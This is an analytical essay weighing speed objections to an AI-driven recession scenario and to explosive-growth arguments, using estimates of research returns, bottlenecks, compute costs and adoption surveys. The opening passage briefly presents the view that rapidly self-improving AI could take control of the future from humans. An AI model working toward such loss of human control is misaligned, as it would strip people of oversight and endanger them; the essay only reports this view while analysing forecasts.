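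Mowshowitz's objection to the pace is, in effect, that the scenario is inconsistent, because AI powerful enough to change the economy this quickly wouldn't leave everything else normal. By 2028 in the scenario, the best AI agents are "substantially smarter than almost all humans at almost all things", and people let them run much of the economy. Mowshowitz argues that such systems would also be improving AI itself very quickly. He thinks that humans would then probably lose control of the future and might all die, so a recession and falling house prices would be minor concerns.

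Whether a slower timetable answers Mowshowitz's argument depends on the reason for the delay. If AI improves slowly, both the crisis and the more extreme events come later. But if AI improves on schedule and companies are slow to adopt it, that delays the recession but not the danger that worries him. His argument also depends on AI speeding up its own development, which is the central assumption behind explosive growth.

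Many economists also worry about the pace, though for less dramatic reasons. On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, published a short statement organised by Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. Within days it had nearly 2,000 signatures, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The signatories warn that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, over "a vastly shorter time frame." They name large-scale job displacement as one risk and big gains in living standards as one opportunity.

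In Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), Korinek, who was on leave from his university to work at Anthropic, said that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, whereas AI "may give us only a few years." In the table of unemployment peaks, when the average search takes ten years, displacing 20% of workers over twenty years instead of two reduces the peak from 18.1 points to 8.6.

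Korinek and Citadel Securities therefore agree that speed matters but disagree about how fast AI will change the economy. Anyone reassured by slow diffusion should, by the same reasoning, be alarmed by fast diffusion. Krugman and Cowen had both rejected the Citrini crisis before they signed the statement. These positions are consistent, because AI can put many people out of work without causing total spending to collapse.

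The signatures are weak evidence about how fast the transition would be. Axios attributes the broad agreement to wording that was "tight and vague", and the signatories give no probabilities. Michael Spence, one of the Nobel laureates, called both the size and the timing of the effects highly uncertain. But the signatures do show that many economists take a very fast transition seriously enough to want preparations for it.

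The economist John Cochrane objected to the call for action, arguing that policymakers would be steering AI before they had any idea what they were doing. He said he was glad nobody had steered the steam engine. If he is right, a slow transition helps mainly because workers, firms and lenders adjust by themselves. If Korinek is right, much of the benefit comes from what governments do with the time, and a slow transition would be more dangerous than the simple model suggests if they wasted it.

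### What an objector has to add

A useful speed objection identifies the slow step, estimates the delay and explains what changes in the meantime. Citadel Securities' argument about computing power does the first of these. If companies rush to automate office work, they will need far more chips and electricity, which will raise the price of computing. Once AI costs more than a worker for a task, firms will stop replacing the people who do it.

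Etzioni replies that this limit is only "a speed bump", because the cost of running AI has been falling about tenfold a year for the same amount of text. He concedes that the cost of a whole task has fallen more slowly, since newer models generate more text per task. Suppose AI costs eight times as much as a worker for some task. If the cost falls tenfold a year, AI becomes cheaper than the worker in about eleven months. If it falls by 30% a year, that takes about six years. If demand for chips raises prices as fast as better technology lowers them, AI never becomes cheaper. So the same limit could delay a crisis or prevent it, depending on how these rates compare.

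In *The Economics of Intelligence*, a later Citadel Securities note, Flight (2026) makes the claim more specific by arguing that the computing power a task needs grows with the square of its complexity. A task ten times as complex would then need a hundred times as much computing power. Falling costs would make up for that in two years at Etzioni's rate, but would take about thirteen if they fell 30% a year. Flight's rule may be wrong, but people can check it, unlike a general feeling that the story is too fast.

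Objectors also need to be careful about how many jobs they think are at risk. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Torsten Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of how exposed jobs are to AI. Measures of what AI could do gave systematically higher figures than measures of what people use it for. The measures disagreed most about the jobs that people consider most at risk, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers. Estimating *D* from what AI could do will give too high a figure if firms never find it worthwhile to use AI for all those tasks, while estimating it from current use will give too low a figure if adoption has only just begun.

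Someone making a complete objection might argue that companies will take ten years to cut a fifth of jobs, not two, because they first have to check AI's work and settle who is liable for its mistakes, and that displaced workers will need two years, on average, to find jobs at similar pay. The number of people without such a job would then peak at 4.0% of the labour force instead of 12.6%, and lenders would have years to become more cautious. A defender of the Citrini scenario could dispute a particular number, such as the two-year search. If AI learns the new jobs too and the average search takes ten years, the peak is again 12.6%, even though the layoffs are five times slower.

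## Does the speed objection defeat the argument for explosive growth?

The argument for explosive growth begins with the possibility that AI will learn to do AI research. Its discoveries would make AI more efficient, so the same computer chips could run more AI researchers, and the next discoveries would come sooner. This is called recursive self-improvement. The growing workforce of AI systems would then also design products, robots and factories, and economic output would grow faster and faster.

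Critics who say explosive growth "would not happen that fast" may mean that each discovery makes the next so much harder that progress slows, or that some work is hard to automate and holds back everything else. Either could prevent explosive growth altogether instead of delaying it.

Unlike the Citrini crisis, the conclusion of this argument is also a claim about speed. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate published in the magazine Asterisk in June 2023, Clancy and Besiroglu defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, sustained for at least a decade. Income per head grew by about 2% a year in that century, so it would have to grow by 20% a year, which would multiply it by 6.2 in ten years. If the same gain took forty years, growth would average 4.7% a year. People would end up just as rich, but the growth would not be explosive by this definition.

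### When each discovery makes the next one harder

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month to explain the problem. After two papers, AI is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need three months to write the six, and four researchers need four and a half months to write the 18. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

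Now suppose the second doubling requires only three papers. Two researchers finish them in a month and a half. If the pattern continues, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so all the doublings, however many there are, fit into eight months.

These cases differ in the return to research, *r*, which is how many times AI's efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. This differs from the *r* for job losses, though 1 is the critical value for both. Each doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last, and twice as many researchers are available to do it, so it takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

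| *r* | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time to a thousandfold gain (ten doublings) | Time to runaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years | Never |
| 0.95 | 1.04 | 71 months | Never |
| 1.05 | 0.97 | 52 months | 15 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 38 months | 55 months |

A small change in *r* can reverse the conclusion because each doubling time is the previous one multiplied by the same ratio. When *r* is 1.2, the doublings take 6 months, 5.3 months, 4.8 months and so on, and their total never exceeds 55 months. When *r* is 0.7, they take 6, 8.1, 10.9 months and so on, and the total grows without limit.

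"Runaway" here means infinite efficiency, which no real machine could reach. Eth and Davidson expect *r* to fall as software approaches the best that a given set of chips can do, so a real runaway would stop at some very high level of efficiency. The threshold also matters less in the short run than it seems. With *r* at 0.95 instead of 1.05, there is no runaway, but the thousandfold gain arrives only 19 months later.

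A pure speed objection changes the length of the first doubling but not *r*. If that doubling takes six years instead of six months and *r* is 1.2, the runaway comes after 55 years. Progress can also be fast at first without a runaway. Eth and Davidson consider a case where *r* is 0.7 but the first doubling takes only a month, because a huge number of AI researchers start work at once. Progress slows from then on, yet AI still becomes about 30 times as efficient in under a year. A critic could therefore be right that AI research has diminishing returns and still badly underestimate progress over the following year.

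### How large is *r*?

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. Eth and Davidson report a central estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. They report 0.8 for computer chess and 1.6 for the data efficiency of systems that learn by trial and error. After allowing for improvements that these measures miss, they guessed that *r* was between 1 and 4.

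They then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world where the number of chips stays fixed. Past researchers had more computing power every year, and some of the progress attributed to their ideas may have come from the extra experiments this let them run.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) show that the estimate of *r* depends heavily on how research effort is measured. When they counted published papers, their central estimate for language models was above 1. They also gave growth rates for OpenAI's staff and computing power, which imply an *r* of about 0.96. Neither measure is good, because language models also benefit from research on other kinds of AI and from work done at universities.

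The correction for fixed chips could be larger than Eth and Davidson allowed. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two thirds of research effort. If only the number of AI researchers can grow, a common assumption about how researchers and computing power combine implies that each estimate of *r* shrinks to a third of its value. All of Ho and Whitfill's estimates then fall below 1, and a runaway on fixed chips would require an uncorrected *r* above 3.

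More recent data haven't settled the matter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which makes *r* exactly 1. But it also cites estimates of efficiency growth for the most advanced models that range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. With those estimates, *r* would range from 0.83 to 2.1. The objection from diminishing returns may therefore be correct, but the estimates vary too much for anyone to rely on it yet.

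### Work that AI can't speed up

Suppose AI takes over tasks that have a 70% weight in the economy's output, and people do the rest. If AI then multiplies the automated work by *x*, output rises by a factor of

(0.7 × *x*^((σ − 1)/σ) + 0.3)^(σ/(σ − 1)).

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to 1/(0.7/*x* + 0.3). A tenfold gain in the automated tasks then multiplies output by 1/0.37, or about 2.7. Even an unlimited gain multiplies it by only 1/0.3, or about 3.3, because 0.7/*x* approaches zero. When σ is 1, the formula becomes *x*^0.7, and output has no upper limit.

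| Elasticity of substitution | Tenfold gain | Hundredfold gain | Unlimited gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 times | 3.3 times | 3.3 times |
| 0.8 | 4.3 times | 13.5 times | 123 times |
| 1 | 5.0 times | 25 times | No ceiling |

A ceiling of 3.3 times the economy's current size is a possibility objection, because a decade of explosive growth at 20% a year would make the economy 6.2 times as large. A ceiling of 123 times is hardly an objection, because the economy would take 26 years to reach it at that rate. A critic who says that "some tasks will always need people" therefore also has to say how large those tasks are and how badly the economy needs them.

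Advocates of explosive growth make assumptions here too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives thinking a 70% weight in research, because about 70% of spending on research and development goes on labour. It also assumes an elasticity of 1, so its formula has no ceiling.

The ceiling of 3.3 assumes that the people who do the remaining tasks get no help. If everyone whose work AI takes over moves to those tasks, 3.3 times as many people do them and the ceiling rises to 11. This possibility was central to the debate in Asterisk between the economist Matt Clancy and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu. Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65% if AI became able to do most or all human tasks, and Clancy put it at 10–20%.

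Clancy described a model in which inventing something requires every task on a long list. If machines do half of them instantly, the other half take as long as before, unless the researchers who used to do the first half move over to help, in which case the work takes half the time. If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year while each task needs 1% more work than the year before, the two effects cancel out and growth stays at 2%, much as it did in the twentieth century. For growth to explode, automation has to become much faster or cover every task.

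Besiroglu agreed that explosive growth most likely needs one of these, but expected AI to provide it, because investors can pay for more chips far faster than a country can raise and train engineers. He also claimed output could rise tenfold to a hundredfold even if AI only ever learned three quarters of all tasks. The formula supports the lower end of that range. With an elasticity of 0.5 and all the displaced workers moving to the remaining quarter, output can rise up to 16-fold. He thought difficult tasks would probably delay the explosion rather than block it, and that growth would jump once AI mastered the last of them.

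Clancy replied that there would be "a billion little bottlenecks". Some of his examples are delays, such as licensing rules that legislatures will eventually change. Others could be lasting limits, such as audiences' preference for human performers. He added that when a service becomes very cheap, it makes up less of the economy, so growth comes to depend mostly on the sectors that AI helps least.

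The steady growth of the last century doesn't show which of them was right, since both expected steady automation to produce steady growth. Clancy's objection starts with speed: he argues that AI will take over tasks gradually. But if it does, growth never reaches 20% a year, so by his definition explosive growth never happens.

The share of tasks that only people can do may also shrink as AI improves, as it does in the model of research in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Today's ceiling may therefore slow growth only temporarily. With an elasticity of 0.5 and no reassigned workers, cutting the human-only share from 30% to 10% raises the ceiling from 3.3 to 10, and cutting it to 3% raises the ceiling to 33.

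### Chips and waiting time

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether better thinking could make up for a shortage of chips. They show that if the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing power is below 1, a runaway on fixed chips is possible only if discoveries get easier as algorithms improve. But if discoveries did get easier, human researchers could have produced a runaway by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

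"Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?" estimates the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing power in AI research, which measures how easily one can replace the other. It uses data on how four AI companies changed their mix of staff and chips as wages and computing prices changed between 2014 and 2024. The first estimate is 2.58, which means that thinking easily replaces computing power. The estimate falls to −0.10 if researchers are assumed to need experiments close in size to the largest current models, so that experiments become more expensive as models grow. A negative elasticity is impossible in the paper's theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that thinking can't replace experiments at all.

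The study has only 27 observations and its two estimates give opposite answers, so it can't support either side. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that the companies always used a third as much computing power for research as for training their models. They warn that if this ratio changed a lot, the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

The number of chips need not stay fixed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and had reached an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. While spending grows that fast, a shortage of chips slows the feedback loop without stopping it. But three more years at that pace would take Anthropic's spending to about $2.6 trillion a year, or around 8% of American GDP. If investors stop paying long before then, the shortage could become a lasting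 limit.

Some research also has to happen in sequence. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, imagines engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to design, install and test one set of changes before they can design the next. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the factory, would let more of them work at once.

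Whether waiting time delays the explosion or prevents it depends on how quickly such tools improve. If they improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the explosion happens as in the simple model. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, it happens later. If they improve just fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate, but growth won't keep accelerating. Trammell says researchers have barely studied which case is realistic.

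Even a permanent delay might reassure people less than they expect. Suppose *r* is 1.2 and the first doubling takes six months, but every doubling takes at least two months because developers need that long to train a new model. The doublings reach this minimum after about three years, and the runaway never happens. AI would still become 64 times as efficient every year from then on. Eth and Davidson also doubt that the minimum would hold, because developers could use some of the efficiency gains to shorten training.

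### Is the feedback loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and eight co-authors worked out what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Their figures imply that doubling AI's efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If *r* is 1, the next doubling needs twice as much research, so those 4.5 points must make research twice as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point.

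They estimate that the actual gain has recently been about 9% per point. The score rose by 16 points between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and the later Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported that another recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. At 9% per point, each doubling of efficiency would take about 1.35 times as long as the last, almost the same as when *r* is 0.7. The loop would speed up AI progress, but it would weaken without more staff and chips.

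The 9% is probably too high as an average. It relies on staff's own reports, and Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported gains of between 1.4-fold and twofold, which would mean only 2–4% per point. Research also depends on chips, so it doesn't speed up by the same factor as the staff do. If staff account for a third of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, even a fourfold gain in their productivity multiplies total research effort by only 1.6, or 3% per point.

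But an average can also hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last nine of the 16 points, the current figure would already be at the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger, and their model doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

AI companies have published other signs of a stronger loop, all self-reported. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic says that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the release of its coding agent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each of the company's engineers added about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also compares Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time, up from 50% for models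 from 2025.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. An OpenAI chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on these agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. These figures show that researchers find the agents worth paying for. But spending is an input to research, and lines of code are a poor measure of discoveries. The comparison of research decisions is more relevant, though Anthropic was testing its own product.

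Outside tests are less impressive. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model. Human volunteers had already made the training 33 times faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that AI agents have made only small contributions to the project so far. The test was hard because the volunteers had found the easy improvements, and by METR's rough estimate each further 1% took a person about 16 hours. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help to pick apples and take the low-hanging ones. If the comparison is right, the agents' early successes will make their later progress look disappointing.

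In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on its index, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Such tests provide little evidence about how useful the models are to a laboratory whose staff check the models' work, but they suggest that AI couldn't yet run the loop alone.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration in AI research might not cause explosive economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that most other work requires. A computer can check within minutes or hours whether a new algorithm runs faster, so AI can practise this work millions of times. It can't get such quick feedback on managing a hospital or winning over a hostile town council. AI could therefore become superhuman at improving its own software while the economy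 continued to grow by 2% a year.

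## How fast is AI spreading through the economy?

AI use is spreading quickly, but the amount of work it saves is growing much more slowly. More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, yet American workers report that AI saves them only about 2% of their working hours. A critic who calls the Citrini scenario too fast needs evidence about what happens after people start using AI, because people can use a chatbot every week without their employers needing fewer staff.

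### Who has access

On 2 December 2026, OpenAI disclosed that ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users and that over 100 million people pay for it, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Its growth has slowed. Weekly users more than tripled from 250 million in October 2024 to 800 million a year later, then grew by half to 1.2 billion in autumn 2026, according to past OpenAI announcements listed in ITHome's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). OpenAI had wanted to reach a billion by the end of 2025, Hess (2026) reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, but got there about eight months late.

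OpenAI's newer personal agents, called dots, matter more for the Citrini scenario, whose fourth link is AI assistants shopping around for their users from early 2027. Dots can already act without a prompt, browse websites on their own remote computers and pay for things. But the user has to confirm every payment, and only American subscribers can use the payment service. The technology is roughly on the scenario's schedule, though its existence doesn't show that insurers or estate agents are earning less.

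The best count of firms using AI comes from the US Census Bureau. Every two weeks it surveys 200,000 businesses, a sixth of its sample, and about 20,000 reply. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a record of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied, reports that 17.3% of firms were using AI in mid-November 2025 and 24.6% in early October 2026.

Earlier figures aren't comparable. Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services". It then began asking about "any of its business functions". *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports that the old figure rose by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025, which puts it a little under 10%. Joining the two series would make AI use appear to nearly double within weeks because of the change in the question.

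Small movements can also mislead. In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo published a chart that appeared to show large companies using AI less. Willison (2026) updated the chart in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* and found that use at firms with at least 250 employees rose from around 30% in February 2026 to about 41% in October. Anyone who took Apollo's chart as a sign that adoption had peaked was wrong. The Census Bureau has since changed the question again, because of an executive order, and now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI". The first two results, 24.2% and 25.0%, are close to the last result under the old wording.

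Surveys from the end of 2025 put American AI adoption at 18%, 41% or 78%, and Allen attributes most of the difference to what they count. The 18% is the Census figure for the share of firms using AI, which counts every firm equally, whatever its size. Only 0.9% of firms have at least 250 employees, but they employ 56% of workers. The 41% is the share of workers who say they use generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, in their jobs. The 78%, from a survey of senior executives, is the share of workers whose employer uses any AI. A critic of the scenario who quotes 18% and a defender who quotes 78% may therefore agree on the facts.

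### How much people use it

The 41% comes from a quarterly online survey of working-age Americans run by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. Their 2024 paper, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, compared the spread of AI with that of personal computers and the internet, counting from the first mass-market product of each. About 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years, compared with 20% who used personal computers within three.

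Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University dispute the comparison with computers in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (summarised in *Lab vs. Life*, from the newsletter Second Thoughts). Computers were expensive, so most buyers expected to use them a lot, but trying a chatbot costs nothing. They think AI may have spread more slowly than computers did if adoption is measured by hours of use.

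Citadel Securities looked at daily use for a similar reason. It argued in February 2026 that if AI were about to replace workers, the share of people using it daily at work would turn sharply upwards, but the data looked "unexpectedly stable". The test is sensible, but "stable" understates the growth. In the same survey, daily use at work rose from about 9% of workers to 12% in the year to November 2025, an increase of nearly a third, about the same as for AI use of any kind. The polling company Gallup found that daily use doubled in about a year, from 8% in mid-2025 to the 16% reported for August 2026 in its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

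Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* notes that surveys disagree, with Hartley and colleagues reporting a fall in AI use at work while both Gallup and Bick's group report continued growth.

Among the surveys that show growth, the figures are lower the closer the measure is to the amount of work AI does. The table adds two series to those above. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) tracks how many workers use generative AI at all, and The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports how much of their time it affects.

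| Measure for the United States | Share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers whose employer uses AI | 78% | November 2025 | Allen |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 45% | Spring 2026 | Bick and colleagues |
| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | 39% | Spring 2026 | The FRED Blog |
| Workers who use AI daily | 16% | August 2026 | Gallup |
| Working hours in which generative AI helps | 6.3% | Spring 2026 | The FRED Blog |
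| Working hours that generative AI saves | 2.2% | Spring 2026 | The FRED Blog |

Saving 2.2% of hours is equivalent to the work of about one employee in 45. The figure is the workers' own estimate, and they may misjudge how long a task would have taken without AI.

The saving was 1.6% about a year and a half earlier. It will reach 10% around 2046 if it keeps rising by 0.4 percentage points a year, or around 2033 if it keeps growing by about 24% a year. On either trend, it will be below 3.5% in June 2028, when unemployment is above 10% in the Citrini memo. This is the best evidence for the speed objection, although better AI agents could make the saving rise faster than either trend.

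AI use is also spread thinly. According to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), at least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80% of occupations and for more than 40% of job tasks, but fewer than 3% of tasks have at least half of workers using it. A firm can dismiss someone if AI takes over most of their job, but it can't easily cut a position when AI takes over a fiftieth of the work of each of fifty people.

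### Output and profits

If workers spent all the time they saved on more work of the same kind, output would rise by about 2%. But when Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years, although 69% of the firms used it.

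The executives and the workers could both be right. Staff may spend the time they save on longer breaks or on checking what the AI wrote. A firm would also struggle to tell a 1 or 2% gain from an ordinary good year. Over the next three years, the executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and reduce employment by 0.7%, so roughly half of the gain would come as extra output and half as fewer workers. Their employees expect AI to increase employment by 0.5%. Even the 0.7% cut that the executives expect is tiny beside the Citrini scenario.

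Far fewer organisations report higher profits from AI than report using it. The software company Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* (2026) reports results from a survey by the consultancy McKinsey. Nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, but only 37% reported a positive effect on profits before interest and tax. For some of that 37%, the effect may have been very small.

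In the first link of the Citrini scenario, customers stop paying for software they could make themselves. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because they could build it with AI coding tools. So the first link does happen, but the figure doesn't show how much revenue software companies lost. One skipped purchase per customer wouldn't be enough to make those companies' lenders fail.

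AI companies' revenue gives another rough idea of scale. Mediasat reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in its latest quarter and that OpenAI takes in $10 billion a quarter. At that rate, the two companies take in $108 billion a year, about a third of 1% of American GDP. In Citrini's example, a company cuts its staff costs by $2 for each extra dollar it spends on AI. If American employers paid the whole $108 billion and cut staff costs in the same proportion, workers would lose about 1.2% of national labour income, whereas the labour share falls by 18% in the scenario.

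This calculation overstates the loss because some of the revenue comes from consumers and foreign customers, and because many firms use AI without cutting staff. But it also leaves out every other AI company. And if AI cost a tenth as much as the workers it replaced, the same $108 billion could replace about 6% of labour income. Low spending on AI is therefore reassuring only if AI stays fairly expensive compared with people.

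### Jobs

Firms rarely report that AI has reduced their workforce. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses extra survey questions that the bureau asked between November 2025 and January 2026. AI had reduced employment in 2% of firms, and 66% of the firms using AI used it only to help people with their tasks. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 former participants in its training programme for small businesses. Among those using AI, 84% said it hadn't changed the size of their workforce, 6% had cut staff and 5% had added some, according to the Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). These owners aren't typical of small-business owners, since they chose to take a business course.

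Job postings also showed little sign of displacement in the spring of 2026. Flight compared postings on the website Indeed with their level in May 2025, when postings for software engineers began to recover. By April 2026, postings were up 18% for both software engineers and accountants, and 9% in both customer service and banking, although postings overall were down 4%. Some readers of his earlier work had suggested that firms were hiring engineers to install the AI that would later replace people. The increases in accountancy and customer service make that explanation less likely.

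Flight also used software to classify what executives said about AI and workers in earnings calls with investors. The executives described AI as helping workers about eight times as often as replacing them. This evidence is weaker, because executives have good reason not to announce that they hope to replace their staff.

Surveys of job cuts can miss hiring freezes, and job advertisements don't always lead to hires. In the Census working paper, firms that used AI in more parts of the business were more likely to have cut jobs. If that relationship is causal, the figure for job losses is low partly because 57% of the firms using AI used it in three functions or fewer. The figure would rise as firms extended AI to more of their work, so it can't be projected forward unchanged.

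### Why use comes before results

Factories went through a similar delay with electricity, a history that the economic historian Paul David popularized. Around 1900, factory owners often replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor that turned the same shafts and belts. This saved some fuel. The bigger gains came mostly in the 1920s, when engineers gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines in the order of the work. By that comparison, a firm that gives everyone a chatbot but keeps its old procedures would not get the bigger gains until it reorganized its work.

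Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades for related reasons. They distinguish four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people adopt the products, and organisations change their procedures and rules to suit the products. Each stage depends on the one before, but the earlier stages also need lessons from the later ones, and these lessons can be slow to gather. An AI program could learn chess in hours by playing itself, but developers of self-driving cars needed years of trials on real roads.

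Organisations learn some of AI's limits through serious failures. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. After such failures, hospitals want evidence before they trust the next tool, and regulators and courts may insist on it. Also, much of what employees know about how their organisation works was never written down, so an AI system can't learn it from documents.

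Second Thoughts raises two replies that people who expect faster change could make. The first is that AI might adapt to work as it is, whereas earlier machines made people rearrange their work. The second is that quick adopters could take customers from cautious firms, as Uber did when it disregarded taxi laws. AI also runs on phones and computers people already own, so they can try it without rebuilding a factory.

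OpenAI's dots give some support to the first reply. They can sign in to websites built for people and watch a user's email and calendar for changes, so nobody has to redesign those services first. The second reply gets some support from Yotzov and colleagues, who found that younger firms use AI more, so part of the change could come from new firms that never had old procedures. McKinsey's results are mixed. The share of organisations putting AI agents into wide use rose from 27% to 40% in a year among those with over $1 billion in revenue, but stayed at 22% among smaller ones.

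These replies are good reasons to expect AI to spread faster than electric motors did. They are less convincing for work where mistakes are serious and hard to notice, because a hospital would still lack several years of evidence that an agent is safe, even if the agent could operate its software. The speed objection is therefore stronger for medicine than for writing advertisements, and a forecaster who applies the same delay to every industry will get some of them badly wrong.

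### Is adoption about to level off?

Citadel Securities argues that people who fear rapid displacement assume the fast middle phase of an adoption S-curve will continue indefinitely. It expects adoption to level off, partly because reorganising a firm is costly and regulators step in.

Technologies usually do spread this way, but it is hard to tell from the early part of an S-curve where it will level off. In the standard version, the logistic curve, the logarithm of *share*/(*ceiling* − *share*) rises by the same amount each year. The table shows two such curves fitted to the Census figures of 17.3% in November 2025 and 24.6% in October 2026. In one, every firm eventually uses AI, and in the other only 40% do.

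| Eventual ceiling | October 2027 | June 2028 | October 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of firms | 35% | 44% | 71% |
| 40% of firms | 31% | 35% | 39% |

After another year the two curves are only about four points apart, a gap that another change in the question could easily produce. By 2030, one is almost double the other. So an objector can't infer a low ceiling from the shape of the curve and has to argue for it from the obstacles.

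We also can't tell from an adoption curve how many jobs are at risk. More jobs would be at risk if a quarter of firms used AI to replace whole departments than if every firm used it to draft emails.

### Will computing become too expensive?

Citadel Securities also argues that a rush to automate office work would raise the price of computing until people became the cheaper choice for some tasks.

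Prices have mostly moved the other way. The tenfold annual fall that Etzioni cites is in the price of a token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. An employer pays for every token a task uses, so if the price per token falls tenfold but the AI uses five times as many tokens, the cost of the task only halves.

Flight explains why the number of tokens grows. An agent that works for hours has to keep rereading its instructions, its earlier steps and the documents it has found, so a longer task needs more steps and more computing at each step. He thinks this will outweigh the gains in efficiency.

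His example is Uber, whose chief technology officer said in April 2026 that his budget was "blown away already." If Uber had spent the whole year's budget by 14 April, it was spending about 3.5 times as fast as planned. But that doesn't show that the cost per task had risen. If the cost per task had been half what Uber planned and it had used AI for seven times as many tasks, its spending would have been the same. Companies usually buy more of something when it becomes better value, so a large bill could mean that AI is replacing more work.

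The fall in token prices doesn't refute Citadel Securities either. Prices fell while hundreds of millions of people started using chatbots, so the supply of computing kept up with that demand. Replacing office workers would take far more computing than answering their questions, and nobody has yet seen what that would do to prices. Tracking the cost of completing the same task at the same quality over several years would decide the matter.

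Even if computing becomes scarce, the workers whose jobs this saves may not be the ones who matter most to the Citrini scenario. Suppose a clerk earns $20 an hour and AI can do an hour of the clerk's work for $10, while a lawyer earns $100 an hour and AI can do an hour of the lawyer's work for $15. If the price of computing triples, those AI costs rise to $30 and $45. The firm keeps the clerk but still replaces the lawyer, and the later steps in the scenario depend on the spending and mortgages of people like the lawyer.

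## How have forecasts about the speed of AI turned out?

In recent years, people who expected AI's abilities to improve slowly have mostly been wrong, while people who expected AI to change jobs and industries slowly have mostly been right. "It would not happen that fast" has therefore been a better guide to AI's effect on employment than to its performance on tests, where it has been a poor one. The evidence on both points is thin, because it consists of a few forecasts that people happened to remember or record.

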